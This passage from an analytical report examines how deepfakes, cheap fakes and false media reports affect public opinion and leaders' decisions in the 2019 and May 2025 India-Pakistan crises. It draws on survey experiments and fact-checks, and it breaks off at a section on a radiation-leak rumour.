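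*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* in which manipulated clips reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

If fake videos of atrocities work the same way, some people will want a harsher response because of a video they already doubt. In that case, counting only the people who believe the video would underestimate its effect. But both studies were about politicians' reputations, and it takes much less to persuade people to think badly of a politician than to want a war.

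### Real and fake recordings in Sudan's war

Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how people reacted to recordings during an actual war, which began in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Mohamed examined 106 of the most-liked comments under the post on X, of which 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust.

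Few commenters mentioned signs of forgery. Among the reasons for distrust that Mohamed identified, 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives and only 10% concerned the use of AI. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording but rejected the presenter's account of it, for example by arguing that the army was right to use the buildings. Mohamed concludes that people's political views did more to protect them from this fake than any skill at detecting AI. Those views would protect them much less against a forgery that confirmed what they already believed about the enemy.

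A false claim of forgery was no more successful. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a genuine leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91% expressed distrust and 2% expressed belief. One commenter said the overlapping voices and the sound of a satellite-navigation device in the background seemed too complex for AI to imitate, an argument that would be weaker now.

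Many more people doubted genuine videos of the RSF's leader, Hemedti. Early in the war, the army's supporters claimed that he was dead and that any footage of him was AI-generated. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, 47% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him thought it was fake or were unsure. In a crisis, a leader may need to deny a report or announce a ceasefire on video, and many people who dislike that leader may refuse to believe it.

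The comment counts are weak evidence of what Sudanese people in general thought. Readers tend to like comments they agree with, so the most-liked ones mainly reflect the views of whoever saw the post.

### What politicians gain by crying fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to find out whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. Participants either watched a video of one of four real scandals or read its transcript. In each scandal, a former politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark.

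In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or called the story false in a statement written by the researchers. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each claim increased support compared with saying nothing, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The gains are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical respondent from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of support.

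| Form of the scandal | Claim that the truth is uncertain | Claim that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear gain | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment with text, a politician's claim that the report was fake reduced the share of people who said they would not support the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even voters from the opposing party became more favourable. Such claims were much less effective against video. The only one that worked was tested just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been unusually strong, though Schiff and colleagues could not establish why it worked.

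Awareness of deepfakes may also add little to what a politician gains from an ordinary lie. In one experiment, claiming fakery earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but it was not clearly better than a simple denial. In another, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the small gain from making it.

Whether a leader can disown a real threat therefore depends heavily on how the public learned of it. A prime minister who promised air strikes in a televised speech would probably gain little by calling the recording a deepfake. The excuse is more likely to work if people have only read about the threat, for example in a newspaper report of a private meeting.

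Even then, the gain may be modest. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, backing down from a specific threat increased disapproval by 36 percentage points. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments with text, claiming that the story was fake reduced the share of people opposed to the politician by about 9 to 12 points. If these figures were directly comparable, the claim would remove a quarter to a third of the added disapproval.

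A threat of war is also harder to disown than an old embarrassing remark, because officials and military commanders may already be preparing to carry it out, and their statements and actions can contradict the denial. In September 2025, President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing items out of the White House was AI-generated, after his own team had indicated it was real. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites an Associated Press report of the incident.

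Schiff and colleagues suggest that trust in video could also keep people from believing a leader who truthfully calls a video fake. But their participants saw only genuine videos, so the experiments do not show how people would respond to an honest denial of a deepfake.

### Correcting rumours in India and Pakistan

Corrections can reduce support for violence as well as belief in the rumour that led to it. For *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (2024), Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui interviewed 1,500 people in Punjab, Pakistan, and 1,800 Hindus in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh between September and November 2022. Respondents listened through headphones to three news bulletins about mobs that had attacked someone because of a rumour. One rumour in India was that a Muslim man had kidnapped a Hindu woman to convert her to Islam, and one in Pakistan was that somebody had burned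 a Quran. Some respondents also heard that journalists from several news channels had investigated the rumour and found it baseless.

On average, the correction reduced support for the mob by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan, and it made respondents in both countries more willing to see the attackers punished. The effect did not depend on how much people already distrusted the minority group. That is encouraging for a crisis between India and Pakistan, in which most people would already distrust the other country.

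In one politically charged case, in which a mob had attacked a Muslim over a rumour about transporting cow meat, the correction made Indian respondents less likely to believe the rumour but no less supportive of the mob. A real tweet in which Modi condemned such violence didn't reduce their support either, perhaps because they doubted that he meant it. A tweet from Imran Khan did reduce support for a mob in Pakistan. If accusations against the rival country are as politically charged as the cow rumours, people might accept that a report of an attack was false and still want to retaliate.

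False beliefs about military strength can be common even before a crisis. *Losing Facts to Fiction* (Mir and Siddiqui, 2022) reports a telephone survey in Pakistan that began in December 2020. Among 564 respondents, 62% believed that Pakistan could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons within minutes, which is far beyond its capabilities. Only 22% believed a true statement that India provides thousands of medical visas to Pakistanis.

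Political knowledge did not protect people from believing flattering falsehoods. Of those who could name Pakistan's president, 79% believed a false claim that the country consistently ranks among the most peaceful in the world, compared with 61% of those who could not. Frequent social media users were no more likely than others to believe misinformation. A false report of a Pakistani victory would therefore reach many people who already overestimate their country's strength, and politically knowledgeable people might be no quicker than others to question it.

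### How quickly a correction would have to arrive

The correction that worked in Badrinathan and colleagues' experiment described a month-long investigation by journalists. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four days, so a similar investigation would have reported its findings more than three weeks after the ceasefire.

Faster corrections usually have less authority. A government can deny a report within hours, and official fact-checkers were active in 2025, but people may not trust either. Pakistanis in Mir and Siddiqui's focus groups said they checked doubtful videos by reading the comments, which is quick but depends on who replies. In Sudan, according to Mohamed, fact-checks reach far fewer people than the fakes, and people accuse fact-checkers of bias when they dislike the verdict.

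According to the earlier estimate from Levy and colleagues' experiment, a prime minister who calls off a promised strike because the video of an attack was fake needs at least two-thirds of the public to accept that explanation. The number of people a correction must persuade depends on how many have already recognised the fake.

If 61.5% of the public recognise the fake by themselves, as in Xue and colleagues' test, a correction needs to persuade only about 13% of the rest. If 43% do, as with the Veo 3 clips in Sarfraz and colleagues' test, it needs to persuade about 42% of the rest. A correction that convinces half the people it reaches would have to reach about 27% of those still fooled in the first case and 83% in the second before the prime minister decides.

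These numbers come from combining experiments on very different subjects, so they are only illustrative. They suggest that a fact-check could be enough when most people already doubt a video, but that nearly every major news channel might have to broadcast the correction within a day or two if the fake is more convincing. Badrinathan and colleagues measured opinion immediately after the correction, so they could not tell how long its effect lasts. In a four-day conflict, the duration of the effect matters less than how soon people hear the correction.

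### Testing fabricated media in a military crisis

A brief search found no experiment that showed people fabricated media about a military crisis and then measured their support for escalation or their approval of a leader who backed down. The closest experiment in South Asia was part of a survey of 1,500 Pakistanis that Mir and Siddiqui began in December 2021. They showed one group tweets from a fake account in the name of a Western woman, which mainly praised Pakistan's scenery, tourism and treatment of women. A second group saw the same tweets and evidence that the account was fake, and a third saw unrelated tweets. Neither the fake tweets nor the correction had a detectable effect on people's attitudes, including their views on policy towards India. But the fake tweets gave nobody a reason to want a tougher policy.

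Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that reading AI-written news stories about North Korea did little to change Americans' policy views. The researchers used a language model much weaker than current ones and did not test video.

A more direct experiment could describe a border crisis and show some respondents a fabricated video of an enemy attack. Half of the people who saw the video, and half of those who did not, would then learn that the prime minister had ordered a strike. The others would learn that the prime minister had held back. If F is approval of the leader who fights and H is approval of the leader who holds back, the extra pressure from the video is

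(F − H with the video) − (F − H without the video)

Another group would see the video followed by a correction, which would show how much of the pressure the correction removes. In this version the prime minister has made no threat, so the experiment measures the video's effect on the inaction cost. Repeating it with a prime minister who had already promised to strike would show whether the video also makes a real commitment harder to abandon.

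The experiment would need about 780 people for each combination of video and decision to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual level of statistical significance. With three video conditions (no video, a video, and a corrected video) and two possible decisions by the prime minister, the total is about 4,700 people. Adding the earlier promise would double that number. Comparing the video with a text report or recycled footage would require more people, and testing a late correction would require interviewing some participants again after a day or two.

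Researchers would also need to ask whether people believed the video, but they could not study only those who did. Believers may already have been more hostile to the enemy, and Petrova's account suggests that a fake can also influence people who doubt it.

The biggest obstacle may be ethical, because a realistic video of an Indian or Pakistani attack could spread beyond the survey and start a dangerous rumour. Schiff and colleagues used real scandals partly to avoid creating new deepfakes, and chose politicians who were no longer active. Researchers could reduce the risk of a rumour by inventing the countries, but respondents would have no existing hostility towards the supposed attacker, so the experiment might underestimate how strongly they would react to a real rival.

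## The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber drove a vehicle full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed at least 40 of them. Within two weeks, India had bombed a site inside Pakistan, Pakistan had shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot, and India had reportedly threatened to fire missiles to get him back. People in both countries followed these events through real news, recycled footage and false claims, many of them from officials and television studios.

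Almost none of the false content was AI-generated. The crisis therefore shows what cheap fakes and ordinary exaggeration could do between two nuclear-armed states.

### From the bombing to the pilot's release

Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM), a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the bombing within hours. India's government, which faced a general election in less than two months, blamed Pakistan and vowed to retaliate. Modi announced that he had given the security forces "full freedom to respond", the American security website War on the Rocks reported at the time. His statement led people to expect an attack but did not commit him to a target or date. Khan replied on television a few days later.

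In the days that followed, the two armies exchanged heavy artillery fire across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. In *The Pulwama Crisis*, Yusuf (2019) describes aggressive threats on both sides but says Pakistan's public statements and private diplomacy aimed mainly at calming the crisis. Yusuf later served as Khan's national security adviser, so his account of Pakistan's restraint is not neutral.

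Early on 26 February, twelve Indian Mirage 2000 aircraft crossed into Pakistan and bombed what India called a JeM training camp at Balakot. It was India's first attack on Pakistan outside Kashmir since their 1971 war. Officials said at a briefing that India had chosen a "non-military terrorist target" and that the operation was over. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of India's approach to these crises, contrasts this measured briefing with the much stronger political rhetoric that India had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff.

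Pakistan denied that there was a camp at Balakot and promised a "fitting response". Yusuf and Zeb (2026) write in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* that Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to find out what the bombs had hit, even though they believed the Indian aircraft could carry nuclear weapons.

Pakistan retaliated on 27 February. In Yusuf and Zeb's account, its air force locked on to military targets in Indian-administered Kashmir and then dropped its weapons about 500 yards away to show that it could have hit them. Indian fighters took off to meet the raid. Pakistan shot down a MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman.

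The same day, Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, the body that decides on the use of nuclear weapons. "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means," Pakistan's military spokesman said. Yusuf considers this meeting the only nuclear signal of the crisis. In a televised speech, Khan warned Modi about the dangers of war and hinted that Pakistan would stand its ground.

India made its most serious threat in private. It reportedly prepared to fire missiles unless Pakistan returned the pilot. Lewis notes in *Night of Murder* that accounts vary between six, nine and twelve missiles, and that the threat may have been a bluff. Pakistani officials said that Khan was ready to reply "three times over". India publicly denied at the time that it had deployed any missiles. Khan tried to speak to Modi directly, but India refused and told him to send any urgent message through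 its high commissioner, Ajay Bisaria.

Indian officials told the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, that Pakistan was preparing for a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told the national security adviser, John Bolton, that India had moved its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo recalled that American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. The Nautilus Institute says this account may be somewhat exaggerated. Both governments also had a reason to alarm Washington, because each wanted it to restrain the other.

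An honest mistake was also possible. On 27 February, Pakistan's foreign secretary told Western ambassadors that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. India's Prithvi missile came in three versions. By 2019, the shortest-range version carried only conventional warheads, while the other two remained with India's nuclear forces. An observer who saw a Prithvi launcher might not have known which version it carried.

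On 28 February, President Trump said he expected "reasonably decent news". Khan then told parliament that Pakistan would release the pilot as a "peace gesture", and government and opposition members applauded. The pilot returned to India on 1 March. During the election campaign, Modi boasted publicly about the private missile threat, saying there would have been a "night of murder" if Pakistan had kept the pilot.

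### Cheap fakes and rumours

False images appeared well before the Balakot strike. Freedman and Williams, who studied information campaigns in four recent crises, cite an 18 February report by the Indian news site The Wire about a photograph of a "slain terrorist" in the Indian media that had been made with an app. After the strike, people shared a clip from the video game *Arma 2* as footage of the bombing, and old video of Pakistani jets as footage of Indian aircraft over Pakistan.

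Other false or doubtful claims spread without images. At a discussion published as the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022), the analyst Michael Kugelman recalled that a Pakistani television journalist with about half a million Twitter followers had tweeted reports of Indian submarines moving towards Karachi. The tweet went viral, and Pakistan's military then said that there was no such movement. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, describes a wave of posts in the first 60 hours after the strike that accused Modi of exploiting the Pulwama bombing. The posts came from both verified accounts and suspiciously obscure ones.

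Pakistan also tried to cast doubt on evidence that was probably genuine. According to an extract from Bisaria's memoir in The Quint, Pakistani officials told foreign diplomats that the video of JeM claiming responsibility for the bombing was suspect, and that neither the weapons nor the flag in it were what they seemed. American, British and French diplomats did not accept this. The officials were trying to benefit from the liar's dividend, though they did not need to mention deepfakes.

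It is hard to estimate how many people saw any of this material. ThePrint quotes a count of 221,000 tweets with hashtags such as India and Pakistan, and 89,000 about the F-16, by the evening of 27 February. These totals include news, jokes and appeals for peace as well as fakes. Freedman and Williams put the number of Indian Twitter users at about 15 million, roughly 1% of the population, so television and WhatsApp probably reached far more people. They cite an article from 16 February that blamed WhatsApp groups for spreading hatred and calls for war, but outsiders cannot easily count what members of private groups see.

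The National Interest's *Dangerous Political Agendas in India and Pakistan are Being Promoted Via Twitter* reports that few prominent Pakistanis on social media encouraged war after the Balakot strike, and that many called for peace.

### What the two governments claimed

The governments and the media close to them told incompatible stories about nearly every stage of the crisis:

| Question | Indian version | Pakistani version | Other evidence |
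|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for Pulwama? | JeM, with Pakistan's support | A local Kashmiri, or perhaps India itself | JeM claimed the attack |
| What did India hit at Balakot? | A training camp, with more than 350 militants dead | A hillside, with nobody dead | Satellite images showed little damage |
| What did Pakistan's raid achieve? | It failed | It missed on purpose | It hit no Indian facility |
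| Which aircraft were lost? | One Indian MiG-21 and one Pakistani F-16 | Two Indian aircraft and no F-16 | Only the loss of the MiG-21 is undisputed |
| Why did the pilot go home? | India's threats worked | Pakistan made a peace gesture | The United States pressed both sides |

The Balakot death toll was probably the most important false claim of the crisis, and it did not depend on a forged image. India's foreign secretary said the strike had killed "a very large number" of militants, without giving a figure. Yusuf and Zeb attribute the figure of more than 350 to the Indian Air Force. When satellite images showed that the bombs had hit little more than vegetation, the Indian government instead called the strike a demonstration of resolve. The Indian foreign minister later acknowledged that the strike had killed no Pakistani citizens.

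India's claim to have shot down an F-16 made the air battle look like a draw. In April 2019, American officials told *Foreign Policy* magazine that a count of Pakistan's F-16s had found none missing. India stood by its claim. Yusuf and Zeb include an Su-30 fighter among India's losses, but India denies losing one. If India is right, Pakistan exaggerated too.

### Public anger and the decision to strike

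Modi had good reason to fear an inaction cost. He was campaigning as a strong leader and had already responded to the 2016 attack at Uri with what he called surgical strikes across the Line of Control. Yusuf and Zeb think domestic politics was the main influence on India's decisions in 2019, and that a different government, or the same one outside an election season, might not have wanted a crisis. The Nautilus Institute's study is more favorable to India but also says the approaching election led Modi to use more force than before. According to The National Interest, the political scientist Vipin Narang told a conference after the crisis that people on both sides had been baying for blood.

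This is evidence that public anger mattered, but false content was not necessary to produce it. The bombing was real, a group based in Pakistan had claimed it, and it was the deadliest attack of its kind in Kashmir in three decades. Doctored photographs may have made some people angrier, but they could have caused the strike only if 40 deaths and an upcoming election had not created enough pressure on their own.

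Modi also seems to have favoured a strike for his own reasons. Sardesai, in *How Pulwama made Modi's Balakot response his 1971 moment*, writes that Modi firmly believed India should abandon "strategic restraint", even if this meant an audacious risk before an election. If so, he saw political danger in acting as well as in doing nothing. An air strike could fail, and even a successful one could quickly be followed by an embarrassment, as happened when India lost a pilot the next day.

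India had other reasons to think a strike was worth the risk. Pakistan had not retaliated for the surgical strikes in 2016, and had denied that they took place. After Pulwama, Bolton reportedly told his Indian counterpart that the United States supported India's right to defend itself. Yusuf argues that both encouraged India to expect Pakistan to absorb a limited attack. Modi could have formed these judgements about Pakistan and the United States without social media.

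The leaders' messages were fairly restrained. Freedman and Williams cite tweets that Modi posted on 14 February, the day of the bombing, and on 16 February, ten days before the strike. The first condemned the attack without naming Pakistan. Khan repeatedly called for dialogue, although he also said Pakistan would defend itself. Both men could probably have roused more public feeling with angrier tweets, as the 2022 experiment in Pakistan suggests.

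This restraint is only weak evidence that Modi felt free to hold back. A leader planning a surprise air strike has a military reason not to advertise it, and Modi had already promised elsewhere to respond. He could also leave the angrier messages to others. Yusuf and Zeb describe his party's election machinery and the Indian media as obsessed with the crisis after Balakot.

In "Thermonuclear Twitter?", a 2022 chapter in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Heather Williams describe viral posts, some with doctored or misleading images, that stoked public outrage in both countries. India's leaders paid attention to public opinion, but the effect of social media on their decisions remains unclear. Of the five links from a false post to a decision, there is good evidence here for exposure, some for demand and perception, and very little for action.

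Williams and the historian Lawrence Freedman similarly argue in their later book that a tweet cannot escalate a crisis by itself, and that military options and political stakes still matter most. They think information campaigns work best on a government's own citizens, because such campaigns reinforce what people already believe. That makes Pakistani posts unlikely to have changed many minds in India, but it also means that a government may struggle to calm supporters it has encouraged to expect victory.

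### Decisions after the strike

The false claims about Balakot came after the strike, so they could not have caused it, but they could have affected Pakistan's decision to retaliate, India's missile threat and the decision by both sides to stop.

If Pakistanis had believed India had killed 350 people in their country, the inaction cost for Khan might have been enormous. His government spent the first day persuading them otherwise, partly so that they would not think India had caught the armed forces unprepared. It had an advantage over most governments trying to correct a false report, because it controlled the site and the truth made Pakistan look less vulnerable.

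Pakistan nevertheless retaliated within about a day and a half. Its leaders had waited to inspect the damage, so they are unlikely to have believed the Indian death toll. They were responding to a real violation of their airspace, and they feared that if they failed to respond again, as they had in 2016, India would conclude that it could attack without consequences. India's boast of a "new normal" increased that fear. But the boast was about India's future conduct, and it would have been just as threatening if Indian officials had told the truth about the damage.

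False content is more likely to have influenced India's missile threat than any other decision in the crisis. Yusuf writes that India's triumphant rhetoric created serious political pressure once Pakistan captured the pilot, and that the opposition demanded an explanation. A public that had just heard about hundreds of dead militants was likely to see the loss of an aircraft as a humiliating reversal. Yusuf thinks India therefore looked for a way to escalate, and that this may well be why it threatened to fire missiles.

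The captured pilot would have embarrassed Modi even if his government had described the Balakot strike accurately, so we cannot tell how much the false death toll added to his embarrassment. India also had a practical reason for the threat, since it wanted the pilot back. Because India made the threat privately, it could have dropped it without the public knowing that it had backed down. Modi made the threat public only when he no longer risked having to carry it out or back down.

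The submarine rumour, a false claim of escalation involving a major Pakistani port, came from a well-known journalist. It could have led Pakistan's navy to take dangerous precautions, but there is no sign that it did. The military knew more than the public about events at sea, and its denial seems to have ended the matter. Rumours about missiles would leave less time for checking. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile could reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and that India's new Pralay missile could reach Islamabad in less than six.

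### Two victories

Both governments could claim to have won. Indians heard that their air force had destroyed a terrorist camp, shot down an F-16 and frightened Pakistan into returning the pilot. Pakistanis heard that India had bombed a hillside and lost two aircraft, and that Pakistan had returned the pilot as an act of generosity. One argument is that these rival stories let both governments stop escalating. Neither public thought that its leader had backed down, so neither had much reason to impose an audience cost.

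The 2016 crisis is a clearer example of this mechanism. India announced that its soldiers had crossed the Line of Control and attacked militants, and Pakistan denied it. Pakistan attributed the deaths of two of its soldiers that night to ordinary artillery fire. The Nautilus Institute argues that admitting they died in an Indian raid would have put Pakistan's government under pressure to retaliate. India also published no evidence of the raid, which made the denial easier to maintain.

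At the Stimson discussion, Salma Shaheen, an analyst who has written on Pakistan's vulnerability to disinformation, explained why the two governments behaved differently. India has a reason to claim more than it achieved, because it needs to satisfy citizens who are angry that it has not acted against Pakistan. Pakistan wants to look like a responsible nuclear power and avoid public demands for retaliation, which gives it a reason to release less information. The two governments can both benefit, because India gets credit for an attack that Pakistan does not have to answer.

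In 2019, Pakistan could not deny that Indian aircraft had bombed its territory, but it could deny that they had hit anything important. Yusuf and Zeb think that India's false claims had opposite effects in the two countries. In Pakistan, the claims made it easier for leaders to show the public that India was lying, which reduced demands for further action. In India, they created a "war frenzy" that made Modi feel he had to come out of the crisis ahead. Pakistani officials then used this pressure on him to persuade the United States that it needed to intervene.

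Both governments also had ways to end the crisis that did not depend on falsehoods. India had actually struck deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan had responded and captured a pilot. India asked for the pilot's release, which Pakistan could easily grant and which allowed Khan to look humane and Modi to look firm. American diplomats pushed both sides towards this result and, in Yusuf's account, persuaded Pakistan to announce a crackdown on JeM. False claims may have made the ending more popular in India without being necessary for it.

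Exaggerated claims about the strike do not seem to have hurt Modi. Gupta found in *How Modi Won the Political War Over the Latest India-Pakistan Crisis* that Modi had soundly defeated his domestic opponents in the contest over how to interpret the crisis, even though the details of the strike remained unclear. His party won the May election by a landslide. It might have won anyway, but other leaders could reasonably conclude that exaggerating a military success carries little political risk.

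Sylvia Mishra, an Indian analyst at the Stimson discussion, was more worried that disinformation would prevent governments from de-escalating a crisis. It undermines the trust each government needs to believe that the other's pause is genuine. Her concern is reasonable, especially when leaders will not speak directly, as in 2019. But she was speaking about disinformation in general and did not say that it had blocked a particular opportunity to de-escalate in that crisis.

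A stronger objection to the false-victory argument is that it considers only one crisis at a time. Modi's government celebrated the 2016 strikes as proof that it could punish terrorism. When militants attacked again at Pulwama, it had to explain why the punishment had not deterred them, and Yusuf argues that only a larger response would satisfy the public. Pakistan had denied that the 2016 strikes took place and had not retaliated, and its leaders feared that doing nothing again would invite a third Indian attack. Yusuf's explanation is not just hindsight, because he had warned of this combination in a 2018 book, before the Pulwama bombing.

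After Balakot, several observers expected the pattern to continue. CIRSD, a foreign policy research centre, thought the Indian government's celebration of its response had left the country less patient. The Nautilus Institute said future Indian governments would find it difficult to rely on diplomacy alone after a similar attack. Raghavan (2019) wrote in *The India-Pakistan Crisis Is More Dangerous Than Ever* that the air battle had raised the stakes of any future clash over Kashmir.

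Leaders can also come to believe their own propaganda. Freedman and Williams cite Lewis's work on this "blowback effect", in which military claims intended for the public influence the politicians who approved them. An Indian leader who believed that Balakot had killed hundreds of militants, and that a missile threat had made Pakistan surrender the pilot, would overestimate what another strike could achieve. There is no evidence that Modi believed the death toll, but his boast about the missiles may have been sincere.

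The evidence that false victories raised expectations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended the fighting in 2019. Each response was larger than the last, and both governments had political reasons not to repeat their earlier restraint. But much of this escalation would have happened without false claims. A real air strike sets a precedent even if it does little damage, and India was already losing patience with attacks by groups based in Pakistan. The false death toll probably made the precedent more attractive by hiding how little the strike had achieved.

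## The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought again from 7 to 10 May 2025, this time with cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and hundreds of drones. Forgers could now make a general appear to say things he had never said, and Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked Karachi's port and that troops had taken Islamabad. Because the conflict combined heavy fighting with a large amount of false content, it is the best available test of whether such content changes what leaders do.

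### Four days of fighting

The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), reconstructs what followed from official briefings, debris, satellite images and press reports, and warns that much remains uncertain. He writes that after Pahalgam people debated the form and scale of India's response but assumed there would be one.

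Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. Seven were close to Indian-administered Kashmir, but the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper inside Pakistan, in Punjab province. India avoided military targets and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, and India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. Within hours, Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed six, and Clary finds evidence for up to four.

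In Clary's view, the fighting could have ended there, since India had hit its targets and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough to deter India. India said Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles that night. India responded on the morning of 8 May with drone attacks on Pakistani air defences, and the two sides repeated the exchange the next night. On the evening of 9 May, after American officials had received what CNN called "alarming intelligence", Vice President JD Vance called Modi to warn that the conflict was likely to escalate dramatically.

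Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at India, and India hit at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base. The explosions there woke people in Islamabad. The base is just over a mile from the organisation responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Early the next morning, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later, the defence minister said that nobody had scheduled one.

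By then the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was arranging a ceasefire by telephone with Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and the Indian foreign minister. India reportedly insisted that any proposal come through the military hotline, which connects the two armies' directors-general of military operations. According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, the Pakistani director-general first called at 9:15 am and got no answer. They spoke briefly at 1:15 pm and again at 3:30 pm, when they agreed to stop firing. President Trump announced the ceasefire about two hours later, before India did.

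### A deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman

On 8 May, a fake video appeared on X in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to regretfully confirm the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference he had given on 27 December 2024. An unidentified forger had added an AI-generated voice.

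The most viewed copy of the clip on X had 824,800 views by 14 May and the next had 365,000, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). Both came from verified accounts, and neither received a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and attach to a post. News18 Bangla then broadcast part of the clip, and the *Times of India*, *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* all reported that Pakistan had admitted the losses. They later deleted or rewrote their stories.

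Fact-checkers were fairly quick, but a full correction still took a day, which was a quarter of the conflict. An account that analyses open-source evidence pointed to signs of AI on the first day. Chatterjee published a full correction, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM at 1:15 pm on 9 May. She had consulted Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that the voice was synthetic and did not match the lip movements. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* reported that Chaudhry had actually announced on 8 May that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones.

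The forged statement contained no threat, so it could not create an audience cost for Pakistan the way a forged promise would. In India it was welcome news, and more believable because Pakistan seemed to be admitting it. That might have made it slightly easier for Modi to stop. More dangerously, the clip could have misled Indian officials, because the fake Chaudhry also pleaded for dialogue and peace, while on 9 May the real Chaudhry rejected calls for de-escalation and said that India "should take a hit". There is no sign that any Indian official mistook the fake for Pakistan's policy.

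### False reports about Karachi and a coup

At about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account claimed that the "entire port" of Karachi was "in ashes". The post gained 2 million views in four days and never received a Community Note, ISD found. Another account illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia, and a third used a stock photograph of the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant firing a missile.

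At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port based on such claims. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) names several outlets that illustrated the story with a photograph of a 2023 naval exercise, and finds that Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, shared the photograph. On 9 May, the port's X account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, a post the port blamed on hackers.

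The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes an anchor on Times Now Navbharat, a Hindi news channel, clapping that day as he told viewers that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. He added that it would be fun if the navy set fire to Karachi's port, and the channel then showed what it said was footage from the city. People in Karachi could see that this was false. A writer for the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, said he had been eating at a restaurant next to the port.

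The Karachi story is the only one of these false reports that may be reflected in official exchanges. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to the Modi government, wrote that Pakistan's director-general of military operations used the hotline on the morning of 10 May to raise fears of an imminent attack on the port. Clary notes that the official timeline does not include this call and that Gupta may have got the details wrong. If the call did take place, Indian warships manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean were a better reason for concern than Indian television reports, since Pakistan's military knew that the port was still standing.

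The story of a coup spread just after midnight on 9 May. According to the Washington Post's investigation, summarised in Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*, an Indian journalist received a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, the state broadcaster, saying that Munir was under arrest and a coup was in progress. The journalist posted this on X, others did the same, and major channels broadcast it. Storyboard18's *Prasar Bharati rebuts Washington Post's false coup claim, demands apology* reports that the broadcaster denies sending any such message.

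The origin of the claim is therefore disputed, but there is no dispute that television channels broadcast it. Khan and colleagues list Zee News and News18 India among the outlets that reported Munir's arrest, a coup and the Indian capture of Islamabad. Munir was still in command. On the morning of 10 May the US State Department announced that Rubio had just spoken to him, which should have been enough to show that he had not been arrested.

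At their briefing on 10 May, Indian officials offered to stop escalating if Pakistan's military did the same. They would hardly have made that offer if they had thought Pakistan no longer had a functioning command. Any Indian leaders who believed the report of a coup in Pakistan might have thought the country was collapsing and that further attacks would defeat it, which would have made war look better than a ceasefire. They might also have feared that nobody controlled Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

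### The rumour of a radiation leak

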